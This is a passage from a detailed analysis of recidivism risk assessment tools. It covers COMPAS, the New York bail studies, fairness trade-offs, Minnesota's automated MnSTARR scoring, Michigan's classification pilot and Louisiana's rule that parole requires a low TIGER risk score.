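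The 2012 analysis also shows how limited both approaches are. Of the people the violence instruments classed as high risk, 41% went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low risk did not. So the instruments were much better at identifying people who were unlikely to be violent than those who would be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report average AUCs from the same analysis of 0.66 for general offending, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences.

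Police work may be an exception to this rough equality. In *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025) reviewed tools that police use to predict outcomes such as repeated violence by a partner. They found a pooled AUC of 0.67, and actuarial tools did better than structured judgement. They concluded that the evidence does not support routine use of most existing tools. Structured judgement may do worse in policing because an officer who completes a form after a call-out has far less time and information than a psychologist in a secure hospital. If so, its value depends on who is judging and in what conditions.

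### Can untrained people match COMPAS?

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported an experiment that seemed to undermine the case for COMPAS, a well-known commercial instrument. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

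The result attracted attention because it suggested that courts were paying for a secret formula that did little better than strangers on the internet. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues replied later that year in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. Several had spent much of their careers developing and studying risk assessment, though none had ties to COMPAS or its maker. They pointed out that the difference of three percentage points was statistically significant, so COMPAS had been more accurate than the strangers.

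Holsinger and colleagues also argued that participants in the experiment had two kinds of help that a judge doesn't get. Participants saw only facts that predict reoffending, which made the task similar to structured judgement. A real file might also contain a victim's statement, details of the defendant's family and much other information that distracts from the prediction. After every answer, participants also learned whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. Holsinger and colleagues compared this feedback to giving each participant years of experience, and said the proper test would be a new set of cases without feedback.

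Some of their other objections are less convincing. They suggested that people with training in criminal justice might have chosen the task because of its title, "Predicting Crime", and that a $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy might have led some participants to look up the best predictors. Both are possible, but they offered no evidence for either.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested the main objections. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people recruited from the same website. They used the original cases, the same county's figures for violent rearrest, and two sets of LSI-R cases from other states. They randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. For the LSI-R cases, they also randomly assigned participants to see either the original five factors or those five plus another ten, on matters such as work, education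 and drug use. Participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and the researchers treated anything above 50% as a prediction of reoffending.

The table gives the results for the two sets of COMPAS cases. For participants who received feedback, it includes only their last ten answers, after they had had a chance to learn.

| Outcome | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
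|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% correct | 62% correct | 65% correct |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 83% correct | 60% correct | 89% correct |

The first row repeats the original finding. Removing the feedback makes little difference there but a large difference in the second row. Participants were told repeatedly that violent rearrest was rare, but without feedback they still predicted it far too often.

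Predicting that no defendant would be arrested for a violent crime would also have been right about 89% of the time. The second row therefore shows that people misjudge how common violence is, but not whether they can tell which defendants are riskier.

To test that, Lin and colleagues ranked people by predicted risk and calculated the share of eventual reoffenders in the riskier half. A random ranking would put about 50% there. With all fifteen factors and no feedback, participants' rankings put 58% there in one state and 57% in the other. The figures were 74% and 62% for the LSI-R, and 80% and 66% for the researchers' own statistical model. When everyone had only five factors, participants generally ranked defendants about as well as the instruments did.

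The gap appeared because the extra ten factors improved the statistical model's rankings but hardly helped the participants. Research on judges suggests that people may use only two or three facts, in which case giving them more would not make them more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001) in which a simple two-factor rule best explained the bail decisions of 75.5% of its participants. Dhami later found a similar pattern in the records of two British courts.

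These experiments leave out much of what professionals do. The participants were members of the public, and all the information they saw was consistent and relevant to risk. Real cases also contain inconsistent and irrelevant information, which should make human predictions worse, but they include useful facts that no form covers. A critic quoted in Scientific American thought that Lin and colleagues had taken feedback too literally, since judges and probation officers accumulate information about people over years. That is fair, but they can learn more about someone without finding out whether their prediction was right. Judges often never find out, and they can find out only about people they released.

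### Judges and bail in New York

Comparing real judges with a formula is also hard because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime or missed court if the judge had released him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge releases 60 of them. Twelve of the 60, or 20%, miss court. The judge may have jailed the other 40 because of something she saw or heard that is not in the records, such as a gang tattoo. If she read these signs well, perhaps 16 of the 40 would have missed court if released. A researcher who applied the 20% rate to them would expect only 8, and would therefore underestimate both the judge's skill and the harm from releasing everyone whose record looks safe.

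Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a partial way round the problem using bail cases in New York. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, these courts assign cases to judges by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar groups of defendants. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and how those defendants behave shows what would probably have happened if the strict judges had released similar people. Researchers can therefore estimate the missing outcomes for many jailed defendants, but not for those whom even the most lenient judges detained. For that group, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under different assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

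They then trained a model on the cases using gradient boosted trees, a machine-learning method that builds decision trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They compared the judges' decisions with what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

In this study, "crime" mainly means failure to appear in court. The model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Racial disparities would also have fallen.

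The judges in the study also seemed to misjudge risk, releasing defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. Many of the mistakes were related to the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

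Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions rather than the defendants' behaviour. Releasing people according to this model's predictions led to less crime than the judges' actual decisions did. The model reproduced how the judges usually weighed a case but left out the variation from one case to the next, and that variation evidently did more harm than good. Judges' inconsistency may therefore explain some of a formula's advantage, even when the formula uses no information that the judge lacks.

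These comparisons treat a release decision as only a prediction, but judges may have other aims. A judge might agree that a defendant will probably miss court but release him anyway because he is the only person looking after a sick parent. Counting this as a mistaken prediction ignores one of the judge's aims, an error known as the omitted payoff problem. The problem is worse at sentencing, where judges are also supposed to consider punishment and deterrence. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law told the judges in their sample to consider only risk. They also checked whether concern for defendants with jobs or spouses could explain the results, and the gains remained. These steps reduce the problem, but a judge may have reasons that researchers haven't thought to check.

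Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same cases using weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. He also found that replacing the judges' bail decisions with a model's was an improvement where they made systematic errors, but that replacing all their decisions gave mixed results, depending on how much weight policymakers place on detention and on misconduct. The New York evidence is therefore stronger for using a formula to correct some decisions than for using it to make all of them.

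The study by Kleinberg and colleagues also provides little evidence about the instruments courts use, because it tested a complex model built for the study, while most courts use a short points scale. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial in Wisconsin to compare the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The recommendations did worse. They had a higher rate of false positives for reoffending and would have imposed cash bail more often than necessary.

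Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated sentencing in Virginia and estimated that if judges had always followed an instrument's advice on keeping people out of prison, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have been imprisoned, but slightly more would have reoffended. The legislature had introduced the instrument to keep low-risk people out of prison, so this was close to what it wanted. The estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. As in the example of the 100 defendants, this assumption fails if judges can see risks that the score leaves out.

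### Can a score be fair to two groups at once?

Average accuracy can hide differences between groups. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, a US news organisation, compared COMPAS scores from Broward County with later arrest records. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly classed Black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people.

The company behind COMPAS and several researchers replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. In their view, a score is fair if Black and white defendants with the same score are rearrested at about the same rate. Holsinger and colleagues say COMPAS passes this test. They add that if the two groups are rearrested at different rates overall, a score that passes must have different error rates for each group.

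In an invented example, a county labels 100 people in each of two groups as "high" or "low" risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high and 20% of those labelled low are arrested again, so the labels are equally well calibrated for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high | 50 (30 with a new arrest, 20 without) | 25 (15 with a new arrest, 10 without) |
| Labelled low | 50 (10 with a new arrest, 40 without) | 75 (15 with a new arrest, 60 without) |
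| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| False-positive rate: share of people without a new arrest whom the county labelled high | 20 of 60, or 33% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False-negative rate: share of people with a new arrest whom the county labelled low | 10 of 40, or 25% | 15 of 30, or 50% |

Among people who do not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in Group B to be labelled "high" risk, which is the disparity ProPublica criticised. People labelled "high" risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, which the tool's defenders cited in response.

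The county could bring the false-positive rates closer together by labelling more people in Group B "high". If it moves 15 people up from the low band, about 3 of them will have a new arrest and 12 will not. The false-positive rate in Group B rises to 22 of 70, or 31%, which is close to Group A's. But only 18 of the 40 people now labelled "high" in Group B have a new arrest, or 45%, compared with 60% in Group A. A judge would therefore have to know a defendant's group to interpret the label correctly.

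No cleverer choice of people would avoid the conflict. Let b be the base rate, v the share of people labelled high who have a new arrest, and m the false-negative rate. Then:

false-positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

For Group A this gives (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, only the first term differs. Their false-positive rates can then match only if there are no false positives, or if nobody who is later arrested gets the label. The same arithmetic applies whether a judge or a formula assigns the label.

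Which kind of fairness matters more depends on how the label is used. If a "high" label means jail, unequal false-positive rates mean that people who would not have reoffended are jailed more often in one group than in another. If the label decides who gets a scarce place on a drug programme, it may matter more that the label reflects the same level of need in each group.

The arithmetic relies on arrest figures that may be unfair. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* challenges the defence of COMPAS on this ground. Its analysis of the Broward County data finds that race has a causal effect on scores, and that models like COMPAS enlarge the bias already in the data. It also disputes the common claim that making a score fairer must make it less accurate. If rearrest is a distorted measure of offending, an adjusted score may be a better predictor of offending even if it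 predicts rearrest less well.

The logic is sound, but the adjustment works only if it goes in the right direction. Arrests may overstate a group's offending for some crimes and understate it for others, as the robbery figures from Fogliato and colleagues suggest. If so, a single correction for all crimes could make some predictions worse.

Evidence on other pretrial instruments is limited. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies that found they generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, though three studies reported weaker predictions for defendants of colour. The review's main test of fairness was whether scores meant the same thing for each group. Comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

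### How reliable are the validation studies?

An instrument's published accuracy may not hold in the place that adopts it. Fazel and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of nine instruments used in sentencing, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. The range was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, so small samples probably account for some of the extreme results. Even in these larger studies, accuracy ranged from barely useful to fairly good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence is too weak to show which instruments predict best, or how well one would work outside the place where researchers tested it.

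Palo Alto University describes an analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), which found that studies by an instrument's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did. The designers may apply their instruments more carefully or be more likely to publish good results. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed a conflict of interest, even though the journals required it. The gap affects structured professional judgement as well as formulas, so it doesn't clearly favour either.

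Selective labels can distort validation too. A study of people on bail or parole covers only those whom a judge or board released, and the instrument may work differently for the people kept in custody. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that field studies rarely discuss such distortions. They place more trust in studies that predict missed court dates or breaches of parole, because these records are more likely to be accurate and depend less on where police patrol. By that standard, the New York study's measurements are more trustworthy because it predicts failure to appear, although it therefore provides less evidence about crime.

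## Why are agencies replacing interviews and hand scoring with automatic scoring?

A probation officer who interviews someone and adds up the points on an LS/CMI form already gets whatever accuracy the formula offers, so an agency needs other reasons to automate the scoring. Supporters argue that automated scoring saves staff time, stops assessors from disagreeing with each other, and lets an agency rescore people whenever their records change. An automated score may also be easier to defend if the person scored later commits a serious offence.

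The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a US Justice Department brief from 2017 or later, counts an instrument as manual if staff have to interpret the facts and type in the answers, even if a website then adds up the points. By that definition, almost all the instruments in American corrections were still manual when the brief came out, though people sometimes call an instrument automated just because it runs on a computer.

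### How Minnesota automated its score

The Minnesota Department of Corrections built the Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) to estimate whether people leaving its prisons would reoffend. It began using the tool in 2013, and caseworkers filled in each form by hand. In November 2016 it switched to MnSTARR 2.0, which needs no caseworker. *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability, Predictive Validity* (Duwe and Rocque, 2017), the main study of the change, describes Minnesota as one of the first states to fully automate the assessment of prisoners' risk.

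This was a smaller change than replacing an LS/CMI interview would be. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR)*, a profile of the tool, lists between 20 and 24 items and no required interview. The study therefore mainly compares two ways of taking facts from a file, and it provides little evidence about what happens when an agency stops interviewing people.

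Zach Hamilton Consulting's *Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) 3.0 Revalidation* (2025) reports that the current version of the tool takes past convictions from the state's criminal history repository. Most of the other data, including age, misconduct, gang membership, visits, education and treatment, comes from the prison department's own database.

The developers chose the factors by drawing 1,000 random samples from the records of people released between 2006 and 2016, fitting a formula to each sample, and keeping only the factors that predicted reoffending in at least half of the samples. This produced four formulas. For men, the formula for new felony convictions has 27 factors and the one for violent convictions has 23. For women, the corresponding formulas have 20 and 19. Each extra point raises the odds of a new conviction by about 5%. A 10-point drop therefore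 divides the odds by about 1.63, which would lower a man's chance of conviction from 30% to about 21%.

### Do assessors disagree enough to matter?

Two officers could put Adam Reed, the invented burglary defendant, in different LS/CMI bands because they judged one item differently. Staff may also have too little training, rush because of their workload, or type in the wrong number.

Researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In its simplest form:

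ICC = variation between people ÷ (variation between people + variation between assessors scoring the same person)

The ICC is 1 if assessors always give the same person the same score, and 0.8 if a fifth of the variation in scores comes from their disagreements.

Random disagreement makes a score less useful because it adds noise. A standard formula from test theory shows by how much:

observed correlation = correlation without scoring errors × √reliability

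Suppose an error-free score would correlate at 0.35 with reoffending. The correlation falls to 0.33 if the score's reliability is 0.9, and to 0.28 if its reliability is 0.65.

Few researchers had checked how well raters agree in practice. Duwe and Rocque cite a 2013 review in which fewer than 4% of the studies evaluating risk assessment instruments had examined this. In a response in the same journal issue, *Automating Risk Assessment Instruments and Reliability*, Cohen (2017) agrees that researchers have neglected rater agreement in favour of predictive power.

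Duwe and Rocque compared caseworkers' scores with software-computed scores for people released from Minnesota prisons in 2014. Agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, which researchers usually call excellent. Land (2017) reports in *Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment* that Duwe and Rocque attributed the agreement to the tool's mostly objective items. An earlier study by Duwe, *The Development, Validity, and Reliability of the Minnesota Screening Tool*, found similar agreement, from 0.79 to 0.96.

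Even with agreement this high, the automated scores predicted reoffending significantly better than the manual ones. They ranked people better, classified more of them correctly and were better calibrated. Duwe and Rocque then divided the men's assessments into five groups and found that lower agreement went with worse prediction. When the ICC was between 0.60 and 0.74, which researchers usually call good, the manual scores had an AUC 0.05 lower than the automated ones.

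If the caseworkers had departed from the software because they knew something important about the person, their scores should have predicted better in those cases, not worse. Most of the departures were probably mistakes. But the caseworkers were filling in a form with fixed rules, so the result doesn't show what they could have added if Minnesota had asked for their judgement.

Duwe and Rocque also estimated that, among the roughly 8,000 people who leave Minnesota's prisons each year, a manual instrument with "good" agreement would produce over 1,000 more classification errors than an automated process. That is about one extra error for every eight people, which seems a lot for a difference of 0.05 in AUC. The number of errors also depends on where the agency sets its threshold, and the Bureau of Justice Assistance does not explain how the difference in AUC leads to this estimate.

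The same brief estimates that replacing the simplest scoring method, which gives each factor equal weight, with the best machine-learning method would avoid about another 1,000 errors. An agency that made both changes could therefore avoid at least 2,000. This total assumes that the two improvements don't overlap. The combined gain would be smaller if the simplest method misclassifies some of the same people whom caseworkers score wrongly, as it may.

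Duwe and Rocque proposed stricter labels for agreement between scorers, with "excellent" starting at 0.95 and anything below 0.75 counting as poor. Many familiar instruments would fall short of that standard. Another study, for example, found an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.65 for the LSI-R, which includes many items that an officer has to interpret. Agencies could improve training and checks, but Duwe and Rocque thought automation would be a better long-term investment.

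### What is the staff time worth?

Duwe and Rocque compared the cost of building MnSTARR 2.0 with the value of the time caseworkers would no longer spend on scoring. They estimated that every dollar spent would return at least $4.35 in the first year and as much as $21.74 after five years. The Bureau of Justice Assistance puts the five-year total at $2.8 million.

These figures are enough to reconstruct the outline of the calculation:

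| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of automation | $2.8 million ÷ 21.74 | About $130,000 |
| Saving per year | $2.8 million ÷ 5 | $560,000 |
| First-year return per dollar | $560,000 ÷ $128,800 (the unrounded cost) | About $4.35 |
| Saving per person released | $560,000 ÷ 8,000 | About $70 |

The five-year return is almost exactly five times the first-year return, so it seems to be based on the same saving every year, with no increase in maintenance costs and no discount for later savings. But Minnesota had replaced version 2.0 by 2025, and the new version required new data, new formulas and an outside evaluation.

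Other agencies might also have to spend more at the start. Duwe and Rocque expect that many, if not most, correctional systems would need to upgrade their computer systems first. If an agency spent ten times as much as Minnesota for the same annual saving, it would recover the cost in a little over two years instead of about three months. That could still be a good investment, but the first-year return would be much lower than Minnesota's $4.35 on each dollar.

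The calculation leaves out the benefit of better predictions and the harm from worse ones. The main claim, that hand scoring takes many hours of paid work, is plausible in any large prison system. Whether the public gains depends on how agencies use the hours saved. Duwe and Rocque suggest that agencies could use them for other correctional work, but an agency could also cut jobs.

Duwe was the Minnesota department's research director and had helped create the tool he was evaluating. He and Rocque called their findings "somewhat preliminary" and said it was unclear how far the results would apply elsewhere.

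### More frequent scores from linked records

An interview records a person's circumstances on one day. If the next interview is a year away, the agency may keep using an outdated risk level for months after the person finishes treatment or starts fighting. Software can recalculate the score whenever the person's record changes, at almost no extra cost.

MnSTARR 3.0 scores prisoners when they arrive, and the score can then rise or fall with misconduct, time without work, visits and participation in programmes. These changes matter more since Minnesota passed a law in 2023 that ties early release to progress in prison, because the state expects to use risk levels in deciding who is eligible.

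Zach Hamilton Consulting tested version 3.0 for the department on 30,141 people released between 2017 and 2021 whose cases had not been used to build the formulas. The outcomes were new convictions within three years.

| Group and outcome | AUC | Share of the higher-risk group with a new conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Men, felony | 0.71 | 54% |
| Men, violent offence | 0.74 | 30% |
| Women, felony | 0.70 | 37% |
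| Women, violent offence | 0.80 | 14% |

The last row has the best ranking. It also has the lowest share of correct warnings, because few women are convicted of violence after release. Six in seven women in that higher-risk group had no such conviction.

The average prisoner's score fell between arrival and release, and people whose scores fell went on to reoffend less. Changes in score are therefore useful for judging risk. Zach Hamilton Consulting describes the drop in scores and reoffending as an effect of good behaviour and programmes, but the data can't establish that, because someone who completes a course may already be more determined to stop offending. People with short sentences had less opportunity to lower their scores, which could be unfair if low scores lead to early release.

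In the evaluation, people of different races with the same violence score had different conviction rates, although the summary reports minimal bias overall. At a score of 75, where the "very high" band begins for men, the rate for Black people was nearly 15 percentage points higher than for Asian people. Only about 2% of the sample was Asian, so that comparison is less certain than one between larger groups.

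The AUCs do not prove that automation improved prediction over the years. The original MnSTARR, scored by hand, had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.81 in Duwe's study. Those figures came from a different period and covered more kinds of offence, and Duwe obtained them by resampling the data he had used to build the tool. The 2025 evaluation was a tougher test because it used later releases, but it did not compare automated scores with manual ones.

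Comparing MnSTARR with an interview-based tool in the same state doesn't settle the matter either. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* examined 131,899 assessments from 2012 to 2022 and found that the LS/CMI predicted reoffending weakly to moderately. Those assessments came from probation agencies, and people on probation differ from people leaving prison, so the LS/CMI's apparently weaker result doesn't show that MnSTARR is the better tool.

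Minnesota has since extended automated scoring to behaviour in prison. *Advancing the Prediction of Prison Misconduct* (2025) describes MnSafeD, which the department introduced in June 2024 to identify the small group of people likely to commit much of the serious misconduct. Among the first 8,631 people it scored, it had an AUC of 0.84, well above the usual AUCs for tools that predict reoffending. Misconduct may be easier to predict because the prison records it, the follow-up takes place in the same setting, and the database already contains each person's earlier misconduct.

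### Defending a decision afterwards

When someone kills after an agency releases him, the public wants to know who decided he was safe. An officer who lowered his risk level has to defend her own judgement. If software produced the level, the officer can point out that the agency applied the same rules to him as to everyone else.

This probably makes automation attractive to agencies, but there is little direct evidence that it drives their choices. Public statements suggest that objectivity is at least part of the appeal. When Michigan announced a new system for classifying prisoners in 2026, its corrections director called the system "dynamic, objective" and based on evidence.

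Automated scoring may offer an agency less protection from blame than it seems to, because people still chose the factors, the threshold and what happens to someone who scores above it. It can also make a bad decision harder to defend if the agency had an important fact in its files that the software never used.

### What do the records leave out?

Databases mostly hold events that someone had an administrative reason to record, such as a conviction, a disciplinary hearing or a completed course. MnSTARR can use records of a man's education and visits, but it can't take into account whether he has fallen out with his brother since the last visit or has a plan for his first night after release.

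Duwe and Rocque recommend replacing some subjective questions with recorded facts. An assessor could check whether someone had any visits in prison instead of judging whether he is a "social isolate". She could also check whether the prison has identified him as an active gang member instead of asking how many of his friends have criminal records. Both substitutes are easier to score consistently, but they measure something slightly different from the original questions. A man may have no visits because his mother lives 300 miles away, and a gang list includes only people staff have noticed.

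The meaning of a substitute measure can also change. In the MnSTARR 3.0 data, 40.5% of people released between 2006 and 2016 had received a visit, compared with 32.9% of those released between 2017 and 2021. The later period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, when many prisons stopped visits, so some prisoners may have lost a favourable factor because of a public health rule. A caseworker would know why these prisoners had no visits, but a formula that counts visits treats them the same as prisoners whose families chose not to come.

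An agency that chooses factors for reliability, and so drops needs such as drug use and antisocial friends because they are hard to score, may lose predictive information along with the disagreement between scorers. Wormith, who responded to Duwe and Rocque in the same issue as Cohen, sees MnSTARR 2.0 as a culmination of the long development of risk assessment. He credits it with features such as separate formulas for men and women and a design based on the local population, but says that its introduction leaves questions for policy and practice.

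To plan treatment, Minnesota piloted a wider system in 2021 that combined the MnSTARR 2.0 risk score with assessments in 13 other domains, covering people's needs and how best to work with them, according to the Minnesota Department of Corrections (2023). Zach Hamilton Consulting also advised the department to collect data on more dynamic factors for MnSTARR. Automation can therefore create new recording work, which offsets some of the staff time it saves.

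An interview also gives the officer a chance to catch errors in the file. Suppose a clerk has attached another man's assault conviction to Reed's record. Software will include the conviction every time it scores him. An officer might copy the mistake too, but if she asks Reed about the assault, he can tell her that he was in another state. Automated scoring avoids the mistakes officers make when scoring by hand, but it keeps the mistakes in the database and removes one chance to notice them.

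Without interviews, an agency could still send people the facts behind their scores and correct any errors before using the result. This would take some staff time, though less than a full interview. It works only if the score is simple enough to explain, which is one reason MnSTARR 3.0's developers chose a points system that is more transparent than version 2.0.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, might also recover information that a database leaves out by reading years of case notes and rating items such as insight or family support. The ratings would still depend on what officers had written down, and ratings of the same notes might change if an agency changed the model or its instructions. Checking that the model agreed with human raters would not be enough, because it could reproduce their mistakes. The agency would also need to check whether the ratings predicted later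 behaviour, and whether they were equally accurate for people with long files and short ones.

### Michigan's plan for prison security levels

Michigan plans to use a new tool to help sort prisoners by their risk of violence. On 29 October 2026, the state announced a pilot in selected men's prisons, in a statement reprinted in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. The Michigan Department of Corrections developed the system with Recidiviz, a technology nonprofit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states.

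Michigan holds about 32,000 people in prison and divides the general population into security levels I, II, IV and V. People at higher levels have less freedom of movement and closer supervision. Those at lower levels may have more access to training and higher education, so a person's level can affect their preparation for release as well as their daily life.

Assaults on staff in the state's prisons rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and assaults on prisoners rose from 481 to 527, according to CBS News. The president of the prison officers' union wanted the department to change how it classified people. The announcement also cites a 77% rise in assaults on staff across US prisons between 2019 and 2024. The rise in violence explains the pressure to act, but these figures don't show that poor classification caused it or that better prediction would reduce it.

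The department expects the new system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately. It also plans to use real-time data for continuing reviews, instead of information that staff collect on a schedule. The size of the expected improvement depends on how the department measures accuracy. If the present system has an AUC of 0.60, a 30% increase would raise it to 0.78. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, so a 30% increase in the distance above guessing, from 0.10 to 0.13, would raise the AUC to only 0.63. The department could also be using another measure, such as the share of violent prisoners whom the system correctly identifies.

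Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement does not explain how the state arrived at the figure. The department has also not said what information the tool uses, whether staff can override the result, or how it will check for bias. It is unclear whether the tool uses AI at all. Recidiviz says its wider platform does, but Michigan's announcement doesn't describe the classification tool that way.

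News reports have added to the confusion. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* reported that prisoners would receive a security level based on the program's determination, which the state had not said. Later that day, the station updated the story under a new headline, *Michigan prisons turn to software to determine inmate potential for violence* (Nissen, 2026).

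Automatic scoring most threatens the role of the staff who now set prisoners' security levels. The Michigan Administrative Code's *Security classification; criteria; security classification committee; levels of custody* defines classification as a determination based on "the experience of correctional administrators". These administrators may consider a prisoner's need for protection, his health, the risk of escape and the safety of others. The rule gives most of these decisions to a committee that the warden appoints, and requires the least restrictive level that meets those needs.

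A prediction of violence covers only part of that list. If the committee receives the score and still considers everything else, the pilot changes the information it uses without reducing its authority. But if the score effectively determines the level, the committee has much less to decide, and the arrangement seems unlikely to fit the present rule.

When a person enters prison in Georgia, an automated instrument weighs several factors to produce a security level. The warden or a deputy then reviews it, according to the Georgia Department of Corrections' *Classification Committee* (2022). The system allows limited overrides, but a manager at headquarters must approve them, so accepting the computer's level takes less effort than changing it. The department also reviews overrides every twelve months.

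Real-time updating creates another problem for any security tool. A violent incident can move someone to a higher security level, where closer supervision gives him fewer opportunities for violence. If he has no further incidents, he may have changed, or the restrictions may just be working. If the tool also rewards training that is harder to get at high levels, he may struggle to qualify for a lower one. Michigan could test for these effects during the pilot, but it would need to publish what it measures.

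The department set 1 December 2026 as the pilot's start date. As of 4 December, there appeared to be no news reports that it had begun.

### Is everyone moving the same way?

Minnesota, Georgia and Michigan are moving towards automated scoring, and some laws go further and make a score binding. But interview-based tools remain common, sometimes in states that also use an automated one. For example, probation staff from 43 Minnesota agencies took part in the study of the interview-based LS/CMI years after the state's prisons had automated MnSTARR.

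England and Wales are automating other parts of the work. Prison and probation staff there use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a hybrid in which software calculates the chance of reoffending and an officer judges the risk of serious harm. The Ministry of Justice has been developing a replacement called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths. It has also tried AI tools that transcribe probation officers' meetings and help them search case records. These tools could save time without replacing the interview, because the officer still meets the person and can ask about something that looks wrong. But a bad transcript or an incomplete search could mislead the officer who relies on it.

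Some agencies have withdrawn automated tools. The Dutch probation service has returned to structured judgement, and police in Durham, in north-east England, gave up their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2020. HART was a random forest that used custody records and other data to predict whether a suspect would commit a serious offence within two years. It was meant to help custody officers decide whom to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Critics objected to its use of postcodes, which can act as a proxy for poverty or race. The force said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet legal and ethical standards. Minnesota's estimate of a $21.74 return seems to leave out such continuing costs.

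## Where does a score settle the outcome without a human decision?

In most of the systems described so far, a judge, committee or officer decides what happens to the person, even if software computes the score. Under a few American rules, the score determines the outcome. Louisiana refuses parole to prisoners whose scores are too high. In federal prisons, a low score entitles many people to use credits toward earlier release. Kentucky releases some people after arrest based on their scores, before a judge has looked at their cases.

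### Louisiana's low-risk rule

Since 1 August 2024, Louisiana's parole committee can release a prisoner only if a validated risk assessment instrument has rated that person low risk. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the parole statute, sets four other conditions. The prisoner must have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence, completed 100 hours of pre-release classes if the prison offers them, finished any applicable drug treatment, and either completed a course in literacy, basic education or job skills or earned a high school equivalency certificate. Every member of the panel, usually three people, must then vote for release.

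Effort in prison therefore counts, but it can't make up for the score. Meeting the other four conditions brings a prisoner with a moderate rating no closer to parole.

The state uses an instrument called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). The statute requires only that the head of the corrections department approve the instrument. It doesn't name TIGER, list its factors or fix the point where "low" becomes "moderate", so the department could change who qualifies for parole by choosing another instrument. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), an article from the university that helped to build TIGER, reports that the state's previous tool, which had 13 questions, rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk, whereas TIGER rated most of them towards the low end. Under the older tool, the same law would have made most prisoners ineligible for parole.

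ProPublica and the New Orleans newsroom Verite News reported in April 2025 that even under TIGER, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings. Not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population for parole.

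One of the 13,000 was Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean as his hearing approached. His daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

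The statute requires a low rating for granting parole, not for holding a hearing. But a hearing that can't end in release has little point, and between 1 August and 13 December 2024 the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. Alexander therefore also lost the chance to tell the committee about his health or question the facts behind his rating.

The board's own rules don't fully reflect the change. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024), a policy dated seven weeks after the law took effect, lists the risk instrument as the last of eight factors to consider, along with others such as family support and a stable place to live. It states that these guidelines are not a "parole release formula". That is true for someone with a low rating, because the panel still has full discretion, but Alexander's rating decided the case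 before the panel could weigh the other seven factors.

### Can a prisoner lower a TIGER score?

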